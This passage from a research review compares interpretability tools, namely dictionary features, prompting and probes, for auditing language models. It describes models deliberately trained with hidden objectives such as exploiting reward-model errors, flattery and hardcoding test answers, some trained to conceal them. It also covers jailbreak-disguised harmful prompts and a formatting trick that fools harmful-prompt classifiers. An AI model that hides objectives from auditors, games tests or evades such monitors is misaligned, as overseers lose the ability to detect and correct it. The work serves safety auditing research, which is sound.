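The Anthropic auditing game mentioned earlier, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), is more direct evidence. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings to score the chatbot's answers. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors.

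The resulting model also exploited the other five errors, and new ones described in a prompt. It had therefore learned a general objective, to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, rather than just 47 separate habits. Further training taught it to hide this objective.

Three of the four teams that investigated the model received a sample of the training data, in which about 450 of 4.5 million text sequences were invented documents. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model knew about the supposed errors. Once a team had discovered this, finding the rest of the list was easy.

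| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours with at least one person working | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data, dictionaries allowed | A dictionary feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data, dictionaries allowed | Features and prefilled replies, then a dictionary feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no dictionaries | Prefilled replies, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
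| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Never found it | More than 14 | More than 70 |

Team 1's success came from a single researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features were active. One of these features was most active on the invented documents. The researcher had to look through almost 200 features to find it because they were inspecting the full stop at the end of the sentence, and the feature ranked much higher on the word "behaviors".

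Team 2 started by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits. They found a feature that was active when the model suddenly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and then examined features with similar directions. One of these led them to 44 of 70,000 training examples in which the researchers had accidentally left tags marking a hidden scratchpad. The team exposed more odd behaviour by using the tags in prefilled replies, where the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. When they put everything they had found into one prompt, the eighth most active feature was about reward-model errors.

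Team 3 also used prefilled replies. In hundreds of samples, they noticed repeated mentions of reward models and of an Oxford study, which appears in the invented documents. They were about to search the training data for those terms when they found one of the documents by searching for a fictional name they had seen elsewhere in the data.

In all three cases, the team based its conclusion on the documents and on the model's answers to questions about them. That conclusion would have held even if the feature had never appeared in another dictionary.

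The game is weaker evidence that a dictionary was necessary. Marks and colleagues later used a small open-source embedding model to search the training data for text similar in meaning to the sentence Team 1's researcher had used, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model, so the feature may have responded to text about AI behaviour in general rather than to anything the model was hiding.

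Features succeeded in some cases where search failed. When the query was a conversation in which the model put chocolate in a recipe, search usually missed the documents, but features for reward-model errors were active. Marks and colleagues also examined the marker that opens the model's turn. Across 100 ordinary questions, 83 features were active on that marker more than 90% of the time, and two of them concerned reward-model errors. An auditor could read a list of 83 features without knowing what to look for. But the researchers already knew the answer before running these tests, and they thought of inspecting the marker only after noticing one of the features there.

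The game was also easier than a real audit is likely to be, because the training data contained explicit statements of the hidden objective. There were only four teams, and they differed in size, so the times in the table can't be used to rank the methods. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can help in principle and that more blind tests are needed. The game does show that someone with no labels and no idea what was wrong can use a feature to find a hidden problem quickly.

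### Features compared with better prompting

People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each is Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and a concern for animals that makes the model withhold information from users who might harm them. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model was trained more strongly not to admit the behaviour.

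The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had one additional tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model.

In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a success rate of about 37% with chat alone and over 50% with the best prompting tools. They later found an error in the training data for some of the models, retrained those models and repeated the experiments. The table gives some of the revised results.

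| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format, many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled replies, many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
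| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools have a second language model write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without the second model, the same methods were no better than chat. Dictionary features gave little benefit on any type of model. The five tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, on average, on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone.

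Features worked as leads for one behaviour, in which the model expresses scepticism about regulating AI only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In the version that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with dictionary features. The agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and found that the model opposed regulation of AI but not of other fields. It based this finding on the model's answers, as the leads approach recommends.

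If features made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 1.5% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence for a single comparison, but the researchers chose this case from 56 models, and luck alone could produce nearly one such gap among them. The agent's path from the features to the right questions makes luck a less likely explanation. But other tools did better. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with generated prompts for plain text or prefilled replies.

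A prompting tool also solved a case where no tool that uses activations helped. One model praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it and treats everyone else normally. When the agent had this model write users' messages, many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version, without labelled examples.

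The dictionary was at a disadvantage in this benchmark. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had released it in January 2025 for the ordinary Llama model, so it couldn't include features learned from the hidden behaviours. The agent also couldn't choose which text to examine, because the tool always returned features from the same 50 general prompts. In Anthropic's game, by contrast, the teams trained dictionaries on data that included the invented documents, and Team 1's researcher wrote the sentence that revealed the feature. AuditBench is therefore better evidence about ready-made dictionaries than about ones built for a particular audit.

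### Having the evidence and missing the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the agent and had a language model judge whether its output contained useful evidence. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never called the plain-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In other runs, a tool's output distracted the agent. Steering towards honesty made models falsely confess to misbehaviour, and the agent spent its time on those confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries put about a third as many questions to the model as agents with chat alone.

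In the most important failure for the leads approach, the agent saw a useful lead but didn't understand it. One model writes code that outputs the expected test answers without solving the problem. The dictionary output for this model included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the hidden behaviour. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was writing the tests' answers into its programs.

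Agents also misread evidence in plain English. Petri's summaries of another model described its hidden behaviour, which was to grow more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, but agents took this for flattery. Clearer feature labels would therefore solve only part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use tools well. Haiku 4.5 is a relatively small model, so the gap could already be narrower with the best current models.

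### Explaining why a model did something

Auditors also use features to explain behaviour they have already seen. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using an automated system called CHIVE. CHIVE finds unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and looks for the cause by editing the prompt and sampling new responses.

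In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short piece of code containing a function that picks a random number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. The names of the function's parameters caused the mistake. When CHIVE renamed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

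Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points. Some agents could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The dictionary tool listed the 15 most active features, with labels, at each of up to 32 tokens per call. The other tools were an activation oracle and a natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to describe an activation in words.

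The table gives AUROC for 1,294 edits on Gemma.

| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and dictionary features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same on a second model, Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, but none of this produced a benefit.

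The tools did influence the agents' answers. With Opus 4.8, dictionary features reversed the agent's answer for 13% of the effective edits and 8% of the ineffective ones, but the corrections and new errors roughly cancelled out. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, although the user hadn't named a streamer. It chose "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder described the activations in terms of famous streamers, so the agent concluded that changing the default would have no effect, but the change removed the behaviour.

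The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 effective edits. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of effective edits and 30% of ineffective ones, but they added almost nothing to what the agent could work out from the conversation.

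### How far the CHIVE result generalises

In a post accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Most of the behaviours tested were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. In system cards, investigators tend to use these tools on more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which the model may represent more distinctly. They also often ask what the model believed, for example whether it knew it was hiding something, which prompt edits don't answer directly. And they tend to report unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in this test.

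They still don't find the result encouraging, because a tool that doesn't help with simple causes may not help with harder ones. They recommend treating causal claims that rest on these tools as only suggestive. They also recommend that system cards distinguish what a tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the conversation alone. That seems right, and it would take developers little effort.

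The paper gives another reason the tools did better in auditing games. Narrow training often leaves an out-of-place concept in the activations, and the auditor only has to notice that it is unrelated to the prompt. In ordinary conversations, the cause is usually something in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place. An undesirable goal that developed gradually in normal training might be hard to find for the same reason.

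CHIVE's biggest limitation for judging the leads approach is that its agents weren't allowed to test their guesses, since running the edit would have given away the answer. It therefore shows that features are poor evidence about causes when nobody checks them, but not whether they help an auditor decide what to check.

Karvonen and colleagues did look at that question on a small scale. They took four cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of strange behaviour, such as answering an English prompt in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every case and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model could come close to the cause of almost any unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100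 guesses.

This is a serious challenge to using features as leads once an auditor has noticed something odd. It would be more convincing with more than four cases and descriptions written by people who didn't know the answers. It also assumes someone has already seen the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can still be useful for scanning large numbers of conversations or finding out what is unusual about a specially trained model. In the refund example, a feature that draws attention to those conversations could be valuable even if any competent reader could then explain what was wrong with them.

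### Testing a lead with prompt edits

CHIVE is also a practical way to check leads. A full investigation, with 10 to 15 experiments, costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, not counting the cost of running the model under study. In the refund example, the auditor might suspect that the model leaves out the refund right because the company's instructions also tell it to keep refunds low. Suppose it does so in 18 of 30 replies with that line in the prompt and in 3 of 30 without it. The rate has fallen by 50 percentage points, with a standard error of

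√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/30 + 0.1 × 0.9/30) ≈ 0.105.

The 95% range is therefore about 29 to 71 points. This is wide, but its lower end is well above zero, so the line affects the behaviour whether or not anyone can reproduce the feature that prompted the experiment.

Rare behaviour takes much more work to test. CHIVE covers only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of replies. An auditor needs about 280 replies to each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% rate from a 1% rate.

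### One set of features per test

None of these tests compared dictionaries trained with different seeds. The teams in Anthropic's game used dictionaries of several sizes. AuditBench used one ready-made dictionary, and CHIVE used published ones for both of its models. AuditBench's 16 runs per model measure how much the agent's success varies when it sees the same features each time, but not how often a new dictionary would have given it the same lead.

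One result suggests that training choices matter. After the game, Marks and colleagues found that dictionaries learned better features for reward-model errors when trained without the chat data, which made up only 3.4% of the original mixture.

The AuditBench figures allow a rough estimate of what an unstable feature would cost. Let *r* be the probability that a newly trained dictionary contains the features that helped with the anti-regulation model. Suppose that the agent succeeds in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without them, as it did with and without the dictionary. Its overall success rate would be

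r × 0.5 + (1 − r) × 0.0625.

If *r* is 0.9, that comes to about 46%, which is close to the published result. If *r* is 0.3, it is about 19%, and most audits would miss the behaviour. A topic as common as AI regulation may well have stable features, but nobody has measured this. Running the same agent with ten dictionaries that differ only in their seeds would show how much its success depends on the choice of dictionary.

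## Whether dictionary features detect known problems as well as probes do

When a feature has led an auditor to a real problem, the auditor can name the problem and collect examples of it. The auditor can then keep using the feature as an alarm, as Anthropic did when it monitored Mythos Preview, or train a probe on the examples. Several groups have tested the prediction that features have their biggest advantage over probes on unfamiliar cases, where probes often struggle, and it has mostly failed. The prediction was reasonable because a probe may pick up accidental differences between its training examples, whereas a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should have fewer ways to go wrong.

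### Harmful requests behind unfamiliar jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of how well dictionaries detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They had expected dictionaries to have an advantage on this task. A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

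The team made the task harder by adding jailbreaks to harmful prompts. A jailbreak is text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also created harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones that ask how many words a dangerous request contains.

The out-of-distribution test set came from other collections and used different disguises. The training jailbreaks were three role-play prompts and a string of characters found by automated search. The test jailbreaks were a role-play prompt called "evil confidant" and a jailbreak from someone known as Pliny. The training set also hid harmful text in word-counting tasks, while the test set hid it in requests to repeat the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 test examples.

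The team compared an ordinary probe on the activations with probes that used one dictionary feature, a few features (a sparse probe) or the dictionary's full reconstruction of the activations.

| Detector | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of about 0.999 |
| Probe on the reconstruction, published dictionary | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
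| Probe on the reconstruction, dictionary fine-tuned on chats | 0.002 lower | 0.039 lower |
| Sparse probe with about 20 features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the ordinary probe |
| Single best feature | Could not fit even the training set | Below the ordinary probe, though sometimes close after fine-tuning |

The sparse probes matched the ordinary probe on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

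The published dictionaries may have lacked features specific to conversations, because they were trained on general text formatted as user messages and not on the model's own chat replies. This could explain why sparse probes did worse than ordinary ones. The team trained new dictionaries on chats and also fine-tuned the published ones on chats. Both methods helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap between sparse and ordinary probes. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference, nor did resetting some features so that training could replace them with new ones. The team warns that noise may have hidden small effects.

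The ordinary probe was almost perfect, so features could at best have tied with it. The experiment also covers only one concept in one model. Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have changed their research priorities, though they did change them after similar results elsewhere. The result is still good evidence against the claim that a few features generalise better than a probe.

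### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report the broadest of those other results. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, ranging from simple ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to harder ones, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

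Each feature probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative training examples. These probes were compared with five methods that work on raw activations, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks.

With this many methods, one will often look best on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked what a practitioner would gain by adding feature probes to an existing toolkit. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and uses it on the test data:

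gain = test AUROC of the method picked from the larger toolkit − test AUROC of the method picked from the original five.

The gain is negative when a feature probe beats the ordinary probe on validation data but does worse on test data. With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure picked a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. This was unsurprising because an ordinary probe can easily find the right direction under these conditions. The researchers expected features to help more when the training data were poor.

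| Condition | What they varied | Result for feature probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unequal groups | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful advantage over logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Eight tasks with translations, altered names or harder examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

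The last two rows compare one feature probe directly with logistic regression, because validation data with wrong labels, or from before the shift, would be a poor basis for choosing a method. In the first two conditions, the procedure chose feature probes for as many as 40 datasets at some settings, so they had many chances to improve the results.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran everything on layer 20 because the ordinary methods did best there, which favours ordinary probes. If a model represents a concept with one clean feature at layer 12 but only in scattered form at layer 20, an ordinary probe can still combine the scattered pieces, while a probe with 16 features may be unable to. Choosing the layer separately for each kind of probe would have been fairer, although it seems unlikely to reverse a result this consistent.

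The first row matters most to auditors, who may have only a handful of confirmed cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, suggest adding many harmless examples, which is simpler than switching to features. They trained several kinds of probe, including feature probes, on one to ten positive examples. For the five best, using 1,750 legitimate emails instead of only as many as there were spam examples raised AUROC by an average of 0.045. In a test of dishonesty, using 340 honest replies raised it by 0.055. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so the result may not hold for subtle misbehaviour. But ordinary examples are easy to collect, and an auditor with three confirmed cases of withholding should use thousands of normal conversations alongside them.

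### Gains that shrank against better baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues found several apparent advantages for features before they improved the competing methods. The clearest case involves information spread over a long prompt. When ordinary probes and feature probes both read only the last token, the feature probes outperformed the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the feature probes instead used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, known as max-pooling, but the ordinary probes still read only one token. Once the comparison included an attention probe, which also reads every token, the share fell to 8.7%.

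The best-known result in favour of features is from early experiments at Anthropic on detecting prompts about biological weapons. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) reported that, with max-pooling, features did slightly better than raw activations on artificial prompts but slightly worse on prompts written by people.

Bricken and colleagues also applied max-pooling to the raw activations, but that is a weak baseline. A feature's highest strength shows fairly clearly how strongly a concept appeared at its peak, whereas the highest value of a single activation entry does not, because each entry mixes many concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that pooling activations this way works poorly. They could not check the original result directly because they did not have the dataset, and bioweapons may be one of the few tasks on which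 features do better.

One of Bricken and colleagues' findings favors dictionary features more clearly. On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in formats such as base64, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. They had deliberately trained the dictionary on a large share of biology text, which probably gave it unusually good features for this task. This is only one task, and they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. An auditor who knows the domain in advance could try the same approach, but would have to train a dictionary for it.

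### Flaws in the labelled data

Features were more clearly useful for finding flaws in the training data. The DeepMind team found that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was active on question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team also found other formatting differences, and removed them before running the experiment described above.

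That clean-up also helped the ordinary probe, which would presumably have learned the same shortcuts otherwise. Its score of 0.999 therefore depends partly on what the features revealed. The team doubts it would have noticed the question marks using probes alone, unless it had read through the data by hand.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. One feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. An ordinary probe could also have exposed this flaw. When they ran their logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text, punctuation marks scored highest.

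In a widely used dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar often disagreed with the labels, and the feature was usually right. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was much more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels, probably because a single feature can barely be adjusted to fit mistakes. Here too, logistic regression could pick out many of the mislabelled sentences once the researchers thought to look.

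Features still have a practical advantage for this job because they separate the differences between the two groups. An ordinary probe combines all the differences into one direction, so the biggest flaw can hide others. For some models, anyone can look up descriptions of the features online. The dictionary can also come from a model other than the audited one, since the flaws are in the text.

Bricken and colleagues also used a feature to attack the classifiers. They noticed that a feature for academic formatting instructions, such as a word limit or a request for keywords, counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the feature classifier and the ordinary one rated almost all of them harmless. Adding phrases they had found by inspecting raw activations, mostly polite thanks, had little effect on either classifier. An auditor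 who relies on a probe could therefore use a dictionary to look for the probe's weaknesses.

### Good features that the search misses

Features can also fail on unfamiliar data because they are narrower than their labels suggest. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after they translated the test sentences into French. It wasn't active on the French phrase. They also had a language model discard irrelevant features from eight-feature probes. On two tasks, this raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drops caused by the shift, so the main problem was with the relevant features themselves.

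In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues studied a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They searched a dictionary of 131,000 Gemma 2 features for ones that detect this, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with answerable and unanswerable questions. On new SQuAD examples, the best features were right about 80% of the time and an ordinary probe about 90%.

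The probe and the features were both erratic on other kinds of question. In one test, the model had to give the age of either a well-known actor or a person the researchers had invented. The probe did badly, while a few features did fairly well. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage. On equations with a missing value, the probe and several features did well at layer 31 but much worse at layer 20.

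When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a feature for each one that was more than 80% accurate. The dictionary had useful features for all these datasets, but the researchers chose the wrong ones when they searched using SQuAD examples. Combining several features improved results on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. An auditor who searches with refund conversations might similarly choose a feature that misses withheld medical advice, even though the dictionary has a better one.

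The ordinary probes have a related problem. When Heindrich and colleagues refitted them on ten random samples of the training data, the resulting directions were very similar, but accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot. An auditor therefore can't infer from a probe's stable direction that its performance on unfamiliar cases is stable too.

### A test with known features

In a real model, nobody knows which features a perfect dictionary would contain. If a dictionary detects harmful intent poorly, its training may have failed, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes this uncertainty by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features.

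Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features behave somewhat like real concepts. Some are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and many can occur only when a broader one is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Each activation has 768 entries, so the features' directions have to overlap. They trained five types of dictionary on this data, each with 4,096 features, and matched every learned feature to the true feature with the most similar direction.

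They scored detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Logistic regression probes averaged 0.980 precision, 0.968 recall and 0.974 F1. The best dictionaries reached an F1 of about 0.88. They were Matryoshka dictionaries, which train small groups of features to reconstruct the activation on their own so that broad concepts aren't split up. Allowing more features to be active at once raised recall but lowered precision, so no setting improved both.

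Every concept in this test is a single direction by construction, which is what researchers designed sparse autoencoders for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the training methods are at fault, rather than the idea that models represent concepts as directions. That conclusion is fair for these data, though both may be at fault in real models.

The size of the gap is less informative, because the comparison favours the probes. Each probe learned from labelled examples and had its own threshold, tuned to give the best F1, whereas a dictionary feature counted as active whenever its strength was above zero. An auditor with labels could also tune a threshold for a feature, which would probably narrow the gap. The dictionaries also had room for only a quarter of the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect real dictionaries to be too small as well.

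### Better dictionaries and simpler tasks

Matryoshka dictionaries did clearly better than the other types on the artificial data, so design matters, and defenders of dictionaries can argue that these tests used immature tools. The evidence for progress is weaker on real activations. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight dictionary types released between October 2023 and December 2024, including Matryoshka, on Gemma 2 2B. Newer types did slightly better at detection, but the trend was not statistically significant, even though reconstruction had improved over the same period.

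Kantamneni and colleagues also mention work by other researchers in which feature probes beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets. The feature probes used every feature in the dictionary and recorded only whether each was active. The ordinary probes read a single token, the same weakness that had inflated the max-pooling result. Recording features this way made no significant difference when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

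Dictionary features work well when the dictionary happens to have one that closely matches the concept. The DeepMind team accepts this and notes that the successes measured against proper baselines mostly involve simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern used to search text). An auditor can easily check for such a match by scoring the best feature and a probe on the same labelled examples. If they do equally well, the feature may be preferable because it is easier to inspect. But the problems that worry auditors most, such as deception and harmful intent, are rarely that simple.

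### Why a reproducible dictionary could still lose

Even if every training run produced exactly the same dictionary, it could still detect known problems less well than a probe, for at least three reasons.

The dictionary may discard information. Write an activation as its reconstruction plus an error, *x* = *x̂* + *r*. The score of an ordinary probe, leaving out the constant *b*, is then

w·x = w·x̂ + w·r.

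A probe on the reconstruction uses only the first term and misses the error. In the DeepMind experiment, leaving out the error lowered performance slightly on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Bricken and colleagues found that adding the error back to their feature classifier let it match a classifier on raw activations wherever it had been behind. Surprisingly, a classifier that used only the error did about as well as one that used the features. They suspect that the sparsity penalty makes features too weak, leaving part of each one in the error.

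High explained variance doesn't rule this problem out. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few activation entries take enormous values on certain tokens. As a result, most of the variation in the activations lies along one direction. If that direction accounts for a share *s* of the variation, the unexplained share *u* is

u = s · u₁ + (1 − s) · u₂,

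where *u₁* is the unexplained share along the dominant direction and *u₂* is the unexplained share of everything else. Dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so *u₁* is close to zero and *u₂* is about *u*/(1 − *s*). For Qwen 2.5 7B, *s* is about 99.9%. The dictionaries explained 99.96% of the variation overall but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction, which is where most of the information about a prompt's content would be.

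Absorption is a second possible cause. Suppose the "withholding information from the user" feature is active on 80% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones, because narrower features have taken over the remaining 20% of cases. If the auditor records only whether the feature is active, its AUROC is

(1 + 0.80 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.875.

A second training run that learned the identical feature would give the same 0.875. An ordinary probe could do better, because the absorbed cases may still share something that the feature misses.

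The concept may also be spread over many features. Harmful intent, for example, could combine danger, violence, illegality and the tone of the request, with no single feature for the whole. Heindrich and colleagues found that larger groups of features were closer in direction to the ordinary probe than single features were, which fits this explanation. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which studied a model trained on particle-physics data, reports an extreme case. An ordinary probe predicted errors in estimating a neutrino's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single feature passed the researchers' tests for that property.

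The DeepMind team thinks several causes contributed to its result. It also came to doubt its original prediction, because a dictionary can have features for misleading cues as well as for the real concept. The feature for question marks was easy to interpret and predicted the labels well, so limiting a probe to a few features would not keep it from using that one.

### How much the seed contributes

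Instability could still make the gap worse, because one run may learn a good feature for a concept and the next may not. Let *P* be the probe's score, *S* the average score of the best feature across many training runs, and *S*\* the score in the luckiest run. The average gap is then

P − S = (P − S*) + (S* − S).

An auditor would gain the second part if every run were as good as the luckiest one. The first part would remain because it has other causes, such as lost information and absorption.

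None of the studies above measured both parts on a real model. Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionaries that others had already trained, and the DeepMind team mostly used published ones that it had fine-tuned on chats. Neither group set out to measure the effect of the seed. The dictionaries that the DeepMind team retrained from scratch did about as well as the fine-tuned ones, so retraining did not help there, but the two sets also differed in their training data.

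On the artificial data, the choice of seed seems to explain little of the gap between dictionaries and probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each type of dictionary with five seeds. For most types, the spread in average F1 was too small to see in their plots, while the gap to the probes was about 0.09. But that average covers thousands of features, so it could hide large changes in the few that an auditor cares about. Gadgil and colleagues' sentiment test on Gemma 2 2B is weak evidence of such changes, since the best feature from eight pooled runs was more accurate than the best from an ordinary dictionary. An unlucky seed may have lowered accuracy by several points there, although the intervals are wide and the researchers didn't test an ordinary probe.

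Delisle and Tan come closest to varying reproducibility and measuring the effect on detection. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when each one was switched off. In five models, only 5–11% of the top 50 features had a match in another run, compared with 47–63% of all features. This happens because a dictionary can rebuild the dominant direction either with one feature that points the same way or with several that point partly that way and whose other components cancel out. TopK training doesn't favor either solution, so different seeds produce different ones.

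Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But when they fitted sparse probes with 20 features on four text-classification tasks, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Individual results ranged from 2.4 points worse to 3.1 points better.

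A change this large might have helped more if instability were the main reason that features detect concepts poorly. But the experiment doesn't test this cleanly, because the share of features with a match across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. The probes also used the features most closely related to the labels, which may not have been among the top 50 that became more reproducible.

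Results were similar for the more stable dictionary that *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* built by pooling runs, whose single features detected concepts only slightly better than those of an ordinary dictionary. The paper also reports that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the signal relevant to the model's predictions, while the rest mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Replacing the rest with reproducible features would therefore help little on the average detection task, though it could matter a great deal for a problem that only a rare feature detects.

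## What an auditor loses by discarding features that do not reappear

An auditor who reports only replicated features discards the rest, usually without knowing what they respond to. The auditor seems to lose little by doing this on ordinary text, but could lose a lot when the audit concerns something rare. There is much less evidence about rare cases.

### What unstable features respond to

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives the most detailed comparison of stable and unstable features, using 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. It defines stable features as those that reappear in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable features as those that reappear in at most 5%. The average stable feature was active on 0.44% of tokens, and the average unstable one on 0.18%.

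A language model labeled the features. Among the labels that predicted a feature's activity well, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%. A typical unstable feature is active on words that begin with "wr", while a typical stable one is active on reflexive pronouns or on words that express uncertainty. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart 88% of the time from the labels alone.

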